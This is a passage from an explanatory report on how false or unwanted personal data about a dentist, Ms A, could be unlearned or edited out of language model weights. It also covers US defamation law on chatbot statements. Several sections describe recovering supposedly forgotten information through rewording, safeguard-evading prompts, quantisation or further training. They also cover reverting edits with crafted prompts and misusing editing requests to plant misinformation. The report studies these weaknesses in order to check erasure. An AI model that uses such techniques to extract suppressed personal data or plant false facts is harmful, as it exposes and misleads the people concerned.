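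## Removing a person's data from the weights by unlearning

To erase the accusation against Ms A instead of hiding it, the company could delete the pages that contain it and train a new model on everything else. Retraining for one dentist would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to get the same result, called unlearning. Germany's regulators leave room for unlearning because they accept further training of the existing model if the company can prove that the data is gone.

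### What counts as forgetting

Call the training data *D* and the pages to be removed *F*, the forget set. The target is the model that the company would have obtained by training on *D* without *F*. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different weights. The definition therefore compares how likely each outcome is. Unlearning is exact if every possible model is as likely to result from it as from retraining without *F*. A looser version allows a small difference. For any group *R* of possible models:

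Pr(retrained model in *R*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(unlearned model in *R*) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome with a 10 per cent chance under one procedure has at most about an 11 per cent chance under the other.

A model can meet this definition and still be able to state what was on the deleted pages. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain that unlearning in this sense removes only the information the model had because it was trained on *F*. If ten websites give the address of Ms A's practice and the company removes one of them from the training data, the retrained model will probably still be able to give the address.

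Deletion makes the most difference for unusual records. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model gives that label only if it has memorised the photograph, because nothing else in the data suggests it. A lone blog post claiming that Ms A lost her licence is similar, so removing the post might well remove the claim.

But the company has to find every copy of the person's data. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed to remove a complete list of corrupted records failed badly when the list was incomplete. They call the removal of listed records "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour from a few examples of it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of listed records. Both papers object to researchers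 using one word for two tasks and then judging a method for one task by a test designed for the other.

### Exact unlearning and its costs

Retraining from scratch without the person's data is exact unlearning by definition, but it requires the company to discard the old model, even if the company handles many requests in one run.

Sharded training reduces the retraining needed to delete data. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known version, SISA. The company divides its training data into separate parts, or shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' answers. It also divides each shard into slices and saves a copy of the model as training moves from slice to slice. To delete a page, the company goes back to the last copy saved before training reached that page and retrains only that shard's model from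 there, without the page.

With 20 shards, deleting one page takes at most a twentieth of the original training. But ten copies of the blog post scattered at random will fall into about eight shards on average. The company also has to store all the saved copies of the models and run 20 models for every answer. Each model has learned from only a twentieth of the data, so it may be weaker. The company has to plan all this before training. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can apply such methods afterwards to a model trained in the usual way, such as Meta's Llama 3.

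A newer approach is to replay the training. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) logged the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the size of each adjustment to the weights. To delete examples, the software goes back to a copy of the model saved before any of them were used. It then repeats the rest of the run with a blank in place of each deleted example, so that everything else happens as before.

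This worked exactly. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, Abdullah X deleted a random 5 per cent of the examples and compared the result with a separate run in which those examples had counted for nothing. All 2,775,208,960 numbers matched. But the replay took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run, so it saved almost nothing. If *m* deleted examples are spread at random over a single pass through the data, the expected share of the run to repeat is about:

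*m* / (*m* + 1)

Replay repeats, on average, half the training run for one page and 91 per cent of it for ten copies of a blog post. It takes little compute only when the pages came late in training.

The experiments also covered only further training of finished models, on a single graphics processor with fixed software, whereas companies train large models on thousands of processors at once. The log was tiny, but it has to keep an identifier for each deleted example. If those identifiers reveal who the person is, the log may need protecting or erasing too.

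### Approximate unlearning

Most research on language models instead changes the finished weights directly. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey published in September, give a general formula. The software looks for new weights that make this sum small:

λ₁ × (forgetting term) + λ₂ × (average loss on text to keep) + γ × (distance from the old weights)

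The forgetting term falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the unwanted text. The next term rises if the model gets worse at other text, and the last term discourages large changes of any kind. The three multipliers set how much each term counts.

In gradient ascent, the oldest and simplest of these methods, the forgetting term is the usual training loss with a minus sign:

forgetting term = −(average loss on *F*)

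Ordinary training lowers a text's loss to make the text more probable, while gradient ascent raises the loss to make it less probable. If *F* contains the sentence saying that the dental authority struck Ms A off, each step makes those words less likely. However, the loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep making the sentence less likely long after the model has stopped producing it. This damages weights the model uses for other sentences, a result researchers call catastrophic collapse.

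*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a replacement for this term that slows down as it succeeds. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of good and bad answers, and uses only the bad ones. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) writes it as follows:

forgetting term = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (*p*new / *p*old)^β)

Here *p*old is the probability that the original model gave to the unwanted answer, *p*new is the probability that the current model gives it, and β controls how soon the push away from that answer weakens. The term can't fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits such a lower limit with making the method more stable. At the start, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β set to 1, it is about 2 per cent as strong once the sentence about Ms A is a hundredth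 as likely as it was. As β approaches zero, the method approaches gradient ascent.

Neither formula includes the model that the company would have got without the blog post. Both only make certain words less likely, which makes other words more likely. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a finding that these can be paraphrases, so a model that no longer writes "struck off" might write that Ms A "was barred from practice".

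Some methods come with a mathematical (ε, δ) guarantee, but most of these rely on assumptions that large neural networks don't meet. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that approximate methods without a formal guarantee fall short of the right to be forgotten. That seems too strict a reading of the GDPR, which requires a company to demonstrate that it complies but doesn't prescribe a mathematical proof. A company that uses a method without a formal guarantee would still have to rely on test results as its only evidence that the method worked.

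### Tests on invented authors and famous people

The best-known test, *TOFU* (2024), uses profiles of 200 fictitious authors written by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 pairs, apply an unlearning method to 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors, and compare the result with a model trained without those authors. For each question, they calculate the probability each model assigns to the right answer relative to wrong ones. They then use a statistical test to check whether the two models' scores differ detectably.

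*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found that forgetting 1 per cent of the authors was fairly easy, but that at 5 or 10 per cent, gradient ascent quickly damaged the rest of the model. Forgetting 1 per cent may have seemed easy partly because the test then has only 40 questions. With so few, the gap between the two models can be about three times as wide as with 400 questions and still go undetected.

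The fictitious writers in TOFU also differ from Ms A in how the model learned about them. It did so in a short final stage of training, from tidy lists that the researchers still had. A real person's details are scattered through the web pages used in the main training run.

*RWKU* (2024) comes closer to that by using facts that models have already learned about 200 famous people, with 13,131 questions to check whether a model has forgotten them. Some are trick questions meant to draw the facts out. According to *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which used the test, other questions check whether the model retains facts about related people and its general abilities. Because RWKU has no comparison model trained without the person, Yoon and colleagues regard it as a test of how well a method suppresses knowledge. A model that refused to discuss the person could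 do well on the forgetting questions.

Comparing an unlearned model with one trained without the data can show whether unlearning removed too much. *UCD* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson, 2025) tested ways to make a model with 13 billion weights unlearn a set of BBC news articles. A model trained without those articles still scored 38 on questions about them and 46 on questions about the articles to keep. After gradient ascent, the unlearned model scored zero on both. After negative preference optimisation, with a term to protect other text, it scored 29 and 34. It had therefore forgotten more than it should have, and its score on the articles to keep was about a quarter lower than that of the model trained without the removed articles.

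Suriyakumar and colleagues' own method came much closer to the target, with 36 and 44. It does not change the main model's weights. Instead, it runs two smaller models alongside the main one, one trained on the articles to forget and the other on the articles to keep, and uses the difference between their outputs to adjust each word of the answer. To "forget" Ms A in this way, the company would have to keep a model trained on the pages she wants erased.

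### When the requests keep coming

A real provider would receive requests one after another. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning with up to 300 requests in a row, where earlier studies had typically used fewer than ten. GPT-4o wrote the texts to be forgotten, which included invented personal details, imitation copyrighted works and harmful material such as rumours. The table gives results for an 8-billion-weight Llama model after all 300 requests. A match of 1 means the model behaves like one that never trained on the forgotten texts. Forgetting too little or too much can lower the score.

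| Method | Match on forgotten texts | Match on texts to keep | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66% | 59% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent, also trained on texts to keep | 0.55 | 0.48 | 62% | 47% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.12 | 0.09 | 58% | 51% |
| The same, held close to a reference model on texts to keep | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61% | 53% |
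| FIT | 0.73 | 0.71 | 66% | 57% |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model. It scored 24 per cent on the general knowledge test, about what guessing would give with four answers per question. Some of the other results are odd. Gradient ascent with added training on the texts to keep produced a model that barely matched the comparison model after 60 requests (0.01) but matched it much better after 300 (0.55), so a company that checked only once could be misled.

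FIT, the paper's own method, did best overall. For each request, it uses a gentler or harsher technique depending on how strongly the text affects the model, and it changes only the quarter of the model's layers that matter most for that text. Still, its match on forgotten texts fell from 0.90 after 60 requests to 0.73 after 300. On a larger model, Qwen3-14B, the match was 0.89 at the end, but the mathematics score was about ten points below the comparison model's.

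FIT also skips passages that closely resemble earlier requests if leaving them out makes little difference to the loss. This protects the model from repeated damage, and an extra check is meant to catch cases where only the name differs. But if a second dentist complained of a nearly identical rumour and the check failed, FIT might skip part of the request. Article 17 contains no exception for requests that resemble somebody else's.

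### What survives and what is lost nearby

No single figure describes how often a model retains information after unlearning, because the result depends on the method and on how hard the tester tries to recover the information. It happens often enough that a company should not assume the information is gone. Yoon and colleagues report that rewording a question, asking it in another language or using a prompt designed to get around safeguards often brings the information back. So does a little further training, or storing the weights at lower precision, which companies routinely do to make a model cheaper to run. A provider could therefore undo its own erasure without noticing.

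However, Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that certain attacks can make a model produce text it never learned, so some apparent recoveries are false alarms. A tester who gets the accusation against Ms A out of the model should therefore try the same attack with the names of invented dentists, to see whether the attack produces the same accusation.

The damage to other knowledge is just as hard to measure. According to the survey, a fixed set of questions can miss gaps elsewhere in a model's knowledge. The survey also describes a comparison of several methods on TOFU in which the ranking reversed when the researchers left out the privacy score. For Ms A, the knowledge most at risk is probably about her colleagues, other dentists with her name, and her own valid registration.

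Changing the weights also doesn't remove information stored elsewhere, such as a chatbot's notes on earlier conversations. The survey describes an experiment that planted secrets in 50 chat histories. With one model, deleting the original entries but not the system's summaries of them left a leakage score of 0.20. Rewriting the summaries reduced it to 0.11, and only deleting everything, or blanking out the secrets wherever they appeared, brought it to zero. If a patient has discussed Ms A's supposed disgrace with a chatbot that keeps such notes, the chatbot could repeat the claim from them.

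### Removing data and suppressing answers

Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning research confuses removing the influence of particular training data from the weights with stopping a model from producing particular content. A method can achieve either goal without achieving the other.

A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information. Conversely, even if a company deletes every record of someone's phone number, the new model may still produce the number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe a case in which a company has removed all of a person's records, but when a user types in that person's age and address, the model combines them with what it learned from similar people and produces a statement about the person's health.

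*Unlearning at Scale* contains a possible example of removal without a change in behaviour. After Abdullah X exactly deleted 400 TOFU questions from a Llama model's extra training, the model scored almost the same on them as before. He had not measured what the model knew before the extra training, so it may never have learned much from the questions.

Bogen and colleagues think the right goal for unlearning depends on the complaint. If someone objects that a company used their data without a valid legal basis, removing the data may be enough, whatever the model then produces. If the harm comes from what people read, the company has to address the model's answers. They doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance and want policymakers to set realistic expectations of what a company's best efforts can achieve.

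The papers that followed mostly accept the distinction but disagree about what to do with it. Yoon and colleagues go furthest, and would let a company say it has "unlearned" data only if it compares the result with a model trained without that data, or with the best available substitute for one. They also discuss the practical objection that users are harmed only by what a model reveals, so it should be enough for the model not to answer. They agree that this is often enough when the only aim is to control answers, but not when the law requires the data's influence to be removed. Germany's regulators make a similar distinction between rectification and erasure.

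Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues question whether the law requires so much removal. They argue that anonymising someone's records satisfies the right to be forgotten, because anonymous data is not personal data. In their system, a company first trains a model on anonymised data and then trains it a little more on the original data. When someone asks for erasure, the company goes back to the model trained on anonymised data and repeats only the second stage, without that person's records. They tested this on tables and images, not on language models. A chatbot would have to learn almost everything it knows about named people in the second stage, so that stage might become long and expensive to run.

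Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that even perfect retraining, the result unlearning aims to match, can expose people who never asked for deletion. For certain computations, an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by requesting the deletion of those records and watching how the results change. The proof does not show that this attack works against a chatbot, but it supports Pesch's warning that removing one person's data can put others at risk.

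### What unlearning could do for Ms A

Unlearning suits Ms A best if the accusation came from a blog. The company could list the post and its copies as the forget set, and everything the model learned from them would be a proper target for removal. Bogen and colleagues mention that a company could also correct data by replacing false text with true text and retraining, so the register entry could replace the blog post.

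Unlearning is poorly suited to a dentist whom the model has confused with another dentist who really was struck off, because the forget set would consist of true reports about the other dentist.

If the model invented the claim, there is nothing to put in the forget set *F*. Removing an empty *F* from *D* leaves *D* unchanged, so the original model already meets the definition of perfect unlearning. The company could spend millions on retraining and get a model that is just as likely to say that Ms A lost her licence.

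The company could still apply gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation to the invented sentence, since both can be used on text that was never in the training data. This would suppress the sentence by changing the weights, so, unlike a filter, the suppression would remain wherever the model was run. But it would have the weaknesses of approximate unlearning, including that paraphrases can get around it.

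Asking the company to delete everything about Ms A could make matters worse. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a model may produce plausible but wrong answers because it has lost the evidence it needed, and they consider this an expected result of removing information. Suppose the model learned from the register and two conference programmes that Ms A is a practising dentist. Unlearning those pages would leave it with no information about her, and Kalai and colleagues would expect a model in that situation to guess.

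Researchers have begun to work on this side effect. The survey lists a test, built from Wikipedia biographies, that checks whether a model makes things up about a person after unlearning. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) presents a method designed to avoid this. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know" about the person. Yoon and colleagues would not call that unlearning, but it is probably closer to what Ms A needs when the claim is invented. She would do well to ask for the erasure of only the false pages, not her register entry.

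### What a regulator could ask for as proof

As Abdullah X notes, nobody can tell from a finished set of weights whether a particular record helped to produce them, so a regulator checking that a page has been removed has to examine the unlearning procedure. For exact unlearning, it could ask for the list of deleted pages, an account of how the company searched for copies, the training log, and digital fingerprints of the data and the model before and after unlearning. An auditor could use these to confirm that the new model was trained on the reduced data.

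Yoon and colleagues' advice to researchers on approximate unlearning is almost as useful to regulators. The company should name the model against which it measures success. If full retraining is too expensive, that model could be a copy saved before training on the blog post, or a smaller model trained with and without the post. The company would have to say how far the substitute can be trusted.

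The company should then ask the altered model and the comparison model the same questions about Ms A, in different wordings and languages, and ask them again after compressing both models and training both a little further. WikiMem's comparison of true and false statements could supplement these tests. In their survey, Xu and colleagues add questions about related facts and general abilities, checks of stored copies and caches, and new tests after every later update. They also insist that the company set the pass marks in advance and count anything it did not test as unproven.

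Suppose that the accusation against Ms A appears in 40 per cent of the original model's answers and 5 per cent of the comparison model's. An altered model that also produces it in 5 per cent of answers may have lost everything it learned from the blog, which is what erasure requires, but one patient in twenty would still read that she was struck off. An altered model that never produces the accusation would protect her better, although it would no longer behave like a model that was never trained on the blog. A regulator that wants to remove the data and stop the statement would therefore have to order each separately, with its own test.

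## Correcting a single fact in the weights by model editing

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact while, ideally, its other answers stay the same. It is the closest technical counterpart to Ms A's right under Article 16 to have a false statement replaced with a true one. Unlearning, by contrast, removes a statement without replacing it.

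### How ROME rewrites a fact

Many editing methods build on Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Before changing any weights, they looked for the point at which a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". They then scrambled the model's internal numbers for the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely. They repeated the scrambled run many times, each time restoring the original numbers at a single point.

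Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one point in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues concluded that certain middle layers work like a store that takes in a list of numbers representing the subject (the key) and returns a list representing what the model has learned about that subject (the value).

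ROME changes one weight matrix in such a layer so that the subject's key produces a new value:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

*W* is the old matrix and *Ŵ* is the edited one. *k* is the key, *v* is the new value, and *Wk* is the value the old matrix gives for *k*. *C* summarises the keys found in ordinary text and directs the change away from patterns that many other subjects share. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and Λ scales the change so that the edited matrix gives exactly *v* for *k*. "Rank-one" means that every row of the change is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

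Suppose that Ms A was born on 11 March but the model outputs 14 March. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a key of two numbers, treats the value as the day itself, and leaves out *C*. Real keys and values each contain more than a thousand numbers, none of which stands for a day. If *k* is (1, 2) and *W* is (4, 5), the store gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 14. The true day minus this result is −3, so Λ is −3/(1² + 2²) = −0.6, and the change to *W* is Λ times *k*, or (−0.6, −1.2). The new matrix, (3.4, 3.8), gives 3.4 + 7.6 = 11.

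The edit may also change other people's birthdays. For someone with the key (1, 1), the answer moves from 9 to 7.2, because that key resembles Ms A's. The answer for someone with the key (2, −1) stays at 3.

In a real model, ROME searches for a *v* that makes "11 March" likely while barely changing how the model continues "Ms A is a". It calculates *k* from her name, averaged over random opening words. The edit is therefore tied to her name, and the model would probably give the same birthday for another dentist called A. The company could add her town to the subject, but then the edit might not work for a patient who types only her name.

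### Many corrections at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, calculates a single change for a whole batch of facts and spreads it over several layers. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) explain in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that MEMIT can install thousands of facts in one pass, but that repeated batches gradually damage unrelated answers.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to prevent this damage by choosing a set of facts to protect, typically 100,000 random ones from Wikipedia. They multiply each change Δ by a matrix *P*, which removes everything that would affect the protected keys, *K*₀:

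(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀

In the birthday example, protecting the person with the key (1, 1) means that any change to *W* must be a multiple of (1, −1). Adding (3, −3) to *W* gives (7, 2), which returns 11 for Ms A and still 9 for the protected person. However, the person with the key (2, −1) now gets 12 instead of 3. With only two numbers in *W*, an edit can protect only one other person. Edits to real matrices can protect far more people, but still a limited number. Few of Ms A's colleagues are likely to appear among 100,000 random Wikipedia facts.

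Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, installing deliberately false facts. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for MEMIT. On closely related subjects that the edits should not have affected, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the right answer a higher probability than the false one in 67.9 per cent of cases, down from 89.5 per cent before editing.

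### Whether a correction holds in conversation

Such scores can be misleading because they compare two probabilities, while a patient reads a whole answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that many tests feed the model the correct words as it answers. If the model writes "14" instead of "11", the test substitutes "11" before the model writes the month. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it would miss the error if the model wrote "11 March" and then added "or 14 March".

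Yang and colleagues edited models on questions the models had answered wrongly, then let them answer normally and had another model mark the answers. Success averaged 38.5 per cent on a Llama 2 model, compared with about 96 per cent in the usual tests. The table shows their results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. GRACE and WISE store corrections in an added memory instead of overwriting the original weights.

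| Method | Usual test | Realistic test | Realistic test, reworded question | Realistic test, after 1,000 edits in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100% | 56% | 58% | 23% |
| ROME | 99% | 69% | 57% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 97% | 65% | 57% | 0% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| WISE | 91% | 12% | 14% | 7% |

GRACE and WISE did badly mainly because the model gave the right answer and then added something false. A single ROME edit worked in about two-thirds of cases, which is promising for research but poor for meeting a legal duty to correct a named person's data.

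In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) also used actual model errors, about 2,000 for each of three models. They tried seven methods and asked about each fact in several ways, including yes-or-no and reversed questions. Most methods helped only slightly or made these answers worse. The exception was putting the correct fact into the prompt, which does not change the weights.

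Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in one direction only. A model that has stopped saying Ms A was struck off might therefore still name her when a patient asks which local dentists have been struck off.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the edits changed the models' answers about other facts concerning the same subjects. On two of the three models, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40 per cent of those answers unchanged. Some of the original answers may have been wrong, but a company that corrects Ms A's birthday should check that the model still gives the right address for her practice.

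Editing did better than prompting in one test where a user repeatedly told the model that its corrected answer was wrong. The model easily dropped facts supplied in the prompt, but ROME and MEMIT edits held up well on two of the three models. However, *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) shows that carefully written prompts can make an edited model return to the old fact. An edit may therefore rectify the usual answer without erasing the old one.

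### Whether the consequences follow

If the company corrects Ms A's year of birth from 1975 to 1980, the model should also give her age as five years lower. Huang and colleagues tested whether edited models get such consequences right, using questions that need up to six steps of reasoning. For example, a model edited to name OpenAI's new chief scientist should also change its answer about where OpenAI's chief scientist was born. Most editing methods left the models worse at these questions than before.

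*SUIT* (2025) reports similar results for 100 single edits about well-known subjects. Outputs about facts that followed logically from the edit were correct in 21 per cent of cases with AlphaEdit, 19 per cent with MEMIT and 26 per cent with SUIT's own method. On one of two tests that required combining facts, all three methods scored zero.

One remedy is to also edit the facts that depend on the corrected one. *ChainEdit* (2025) gives the example of a model that has been edited to name Carol as Alice's father but still names Rose as her mother. The method applies the rule that a person's mother is their father's spouse, asks the model whom Carol married, and edits it to name that person, Mary, as Alice's mother. In a real family, the father's spouse may be a stepmother, so correcting one item of personal data could make another false. The rule for calculating age from date of birth is safer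 because it is arithmetic, although it also requires today's date.

In *K-Edit*, Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) instead take related facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and report significant gains on multi-step questions. A newer method, described in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), scored 9.4 per cent higher than the best earlier method on 200 such questions. Both approaches help private individuals less, since a knowledge graph may contain nothing about, for example, a dentist.

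An edited model can also retain other facts that imply the old one. *ThinkEval* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, "deep editing", under which nobody can work out the old fact within a set number of steps from what the model retains. A model with a corrected birth year for Ms A would fail if it still gave 1993 as the year she turned 18.

Further training may lead a model to apply a correction more widely than editing does. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested prompting, weight editing, and training on artificial documents that treated the fact as true as ways to give models 24 false facts. Edited models struggled to use the new fact in other contexts. Prompted and trained models applied it in practical tasks and in reasoning several steps removed from it, except when it was egregiously false. A true correction should be plausible enough that this exception doesn't apply.

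Most of the single-edit results cited here come from open models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they do not show how well a provider could edit its largest current model.

### After thousands of edits

Suresh and Hariharan repeated the AlphaEdit experiments and confirmed the main results for 2,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one only 49 per cent of the time, which is about chance. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from roughly 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. GPT-J, an older model, also dropped to 48 per cent after 5,000 edits but returned to 98 per cent after 10,000, and they could not tell whether this recovery was real.

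AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, two models with a different internal design. On the models where it seemed to work, the text they produced after editing was often incoherent. This may be due to a fault in the published code, but it again shows the danger of checking probabilities without reading the answers.

Storing corrections in an added memory works better for large numbers of edits. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, made 50,000 edits in a row and kept an overall score above 0.93 on a standard question-answering test. Their method stores each correction beside one layer and retrieves it when a question resembles the stored key. Ten thousand correction requests would not be many for a chatbot with a billion users, so a large provider would probably need a method like this. But anyone who runs the model without the added memory gets the uncorrected answers.

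### Installing "was never struck off"

Correcting a fact by model editing requires a true value to replace the false one. When ChatGPT told people that Alexander Hanff, a privacy campaigner, was dead, the value "alive" would have corrected the error. According to Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Hanff reported that OpenAI put a filter on his name instead. Binns could also supply a true value, because he works at Oxford and an apparently AI-generated quotation placed him at Cambridge.

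Ms A's complaint concerns something that never happened. Editing methods usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ms A", "registration status" and "registered". Setting the object to "registered" would help, but it would not rule out that the authority struck her off in 2021 and restored her in 2023. "Was never struck off" is more precise, but it puts her name beside the accusation. If the edit only partly worked, the model might associate her with being struck off and omit the "never".

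Training data also contains few such sentences about ordinary people. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) notes that encyclopaedias contain mostly positive statements. Newspapers and blogs publish denials, but rarely about people whom nobody has publicly accused.

The best value for Ms A is probably a dated statement that she is registered, like the one a provider could add to the model's hidden instructions. The company would still have to ask the model about her past and check whether it repeats the old claim.

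### Teaching the model to say that it does not know

Another option is to edit the model to answer "I don't know". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tried this with 40 facts that a Llama 2 model had learned in its main training, and measured how much of the original answer's wording still appeared. Editing with AlphaEdit reduced this overlap from 0.82 to 0.08, or to 0.14 when they reworded the questions. The overlap was 0.69 on the facts the model was supposed to keep, so the edit did some damage to those too.

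Li and colleagues found that AlphaEdit and WISE worked better overall than the four unlearning methods they tested on such facts. But when the model had learned the facts in a short later stage of training, AlphaEdit lowered the overlap score on the facts it was supposed to keep from 1.0 to 0.25.

AlphaEdit also sometimes produced strange fragments instead of a refusal. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write a suitable refusal for each question and used that as the new answer. Twenty people rated AlphaEdit's answers after this change as more trustworthy and closer to the question. Because many questions can share one refusal, they could also merge several questions into a single edit, which let ROME and MEMIT handle 80 facts nearly as well as AlphaEdit.

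Training a model to decline whenever it lacks reliable information would also protect people who have never complained, but it is hard to do well. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that such training can leave a model refusing too often or still inventing answers. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites findings that learned refusal transfers poorly to new subjects and that later fine-tuning can erode it. *PhantomBench* adds that training models to reason can weaken this refusal behavior.

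When a model has invented an accusation against Ms A, editing it to answer "I don't know" has the advantage that she doesn't need to supply a document and the company doesn't need to establish the right answer. The same edit falls short of rectification if the model gets her birthday wrong, because she can supply the correct date.

### Checking the correction

A dentist who really was struck off could ask the company to edit the model to insert a false claim that she is registered. Checking her identity wouldn't stop this, because she is who she says she is. A register extract would not be hard to forge. Meng and colleagues themselves warn that people could use direct editing to put malicious misinformation into a model.

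The company should therefore check the register itself instead of relying on a document from the person who wants the change. If no independent source exists, editing the model to answer "I don't know" would be safer than inserting the complainant's version. A fraudster could still misuse that edit to hide a true report. A sensible threshold for hiding a published report would be the test from *TU and RE v Google*, which requires evidence that makes the error obvious.

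Like a block, an edit needs regular review, because a later change in the register would make the edited fact false. The company should record every edit, the evidence for it and a date for checking it again.

### New models and old copies

OpenAI says it tries fine-tuning before it blocks a person's details. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but OpenAI did not describe a ROME-style edit of a single fact to the Italian or Canadian regulators. *K-Edit*, a research paper by a team that includes Amazon employees, shows commercial interest in editing but does not describe how Amazon answers requests.

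An edit changes only one set of weights. ROME calculates its key and value from a particular model's internal numbers, so the company would have to recalculate them for the next model, and might have to do so after further training of the same one. If the blog post about Ms A is still in the training data, the next model could learn the accusation again.

Published weights are harder to correct. The developer could send a rank-one edit to known users as part of its duty to notify recipients, and the file would be small. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 14,000 columns, which holds 56 million numbers, one list of 4,000 numbers and another of 14,000 describe the whole change. But the edit may not work on copies that users have trained further, and nobody can make an anonymous downloader install it.

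*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that a ROME edit leaves a pattern in the weights from which a researcher may identify the changed layer and the kind of fact edited. This pattern could help a regulator confirm that the company made the correction, but it could also reveal something about the complaint to anyone else who has the weights.

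## Defamation suits against model providers in the United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to the GDPR, so Americans who object to a chatbot's false statements about them have turned to defamation law. The law professor Eugene Volokh, who follows these suits in *Large Libel Models*, a series of posts at Reason, had counted nine by the summer of 2026. No plaintiff is known to have won at trial.

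### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is mostly state law, so the details vary by state. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements under Delaware law. The statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party, be understood by that third party as defamatory, and cause injury. It must also be a false statement of fact rather than an opinion.

A defamatory statement must reach at least one person other than its subject, which lawyers call "publication". In Ms A's case, the patient who read that she had lost her licence would be enough. Arve Hjalmar Holmen might fail to meet this requirement if he sued in the United States over the invented murders, because he had asked ChatGPT about himself and nobody else is known to have received that answer. The GDPR does not require publication.

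The plaintiff must also show fault. A private person such as Ms A generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable one would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. The plaintiff must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, but need not show spite. The evidence must be clear and convincing, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

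If the defendant is a company, a public figure must prove that the people there who were responsible for the publication had this state of mind. This requirement is difficult to apply to a chatbot, because nobody at the company reads its statements before the user does.

Many states presume harm when the accusation is serious enough, a rule called defamation per se. A false claim of professional misconduct traditionally qualifies. Tennessee does not presume harm, but evidence of humiliation or emotional distress is enough to prove it.

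### Why Section 230 may not protect a model's output

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually prevents Americans from suing a social network over a user's post. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company that helped create a statement can therefore lose the protection for it.

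Section 230 protects a forum if someone writes on it that Ms A lost her licence, but if a chatbot invents the sentence, no other person has written it. Volokh and Bambauer say in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) discusses *Bouck*, a ruling under which a platform's generative AI tools can make the platform a creator of content.

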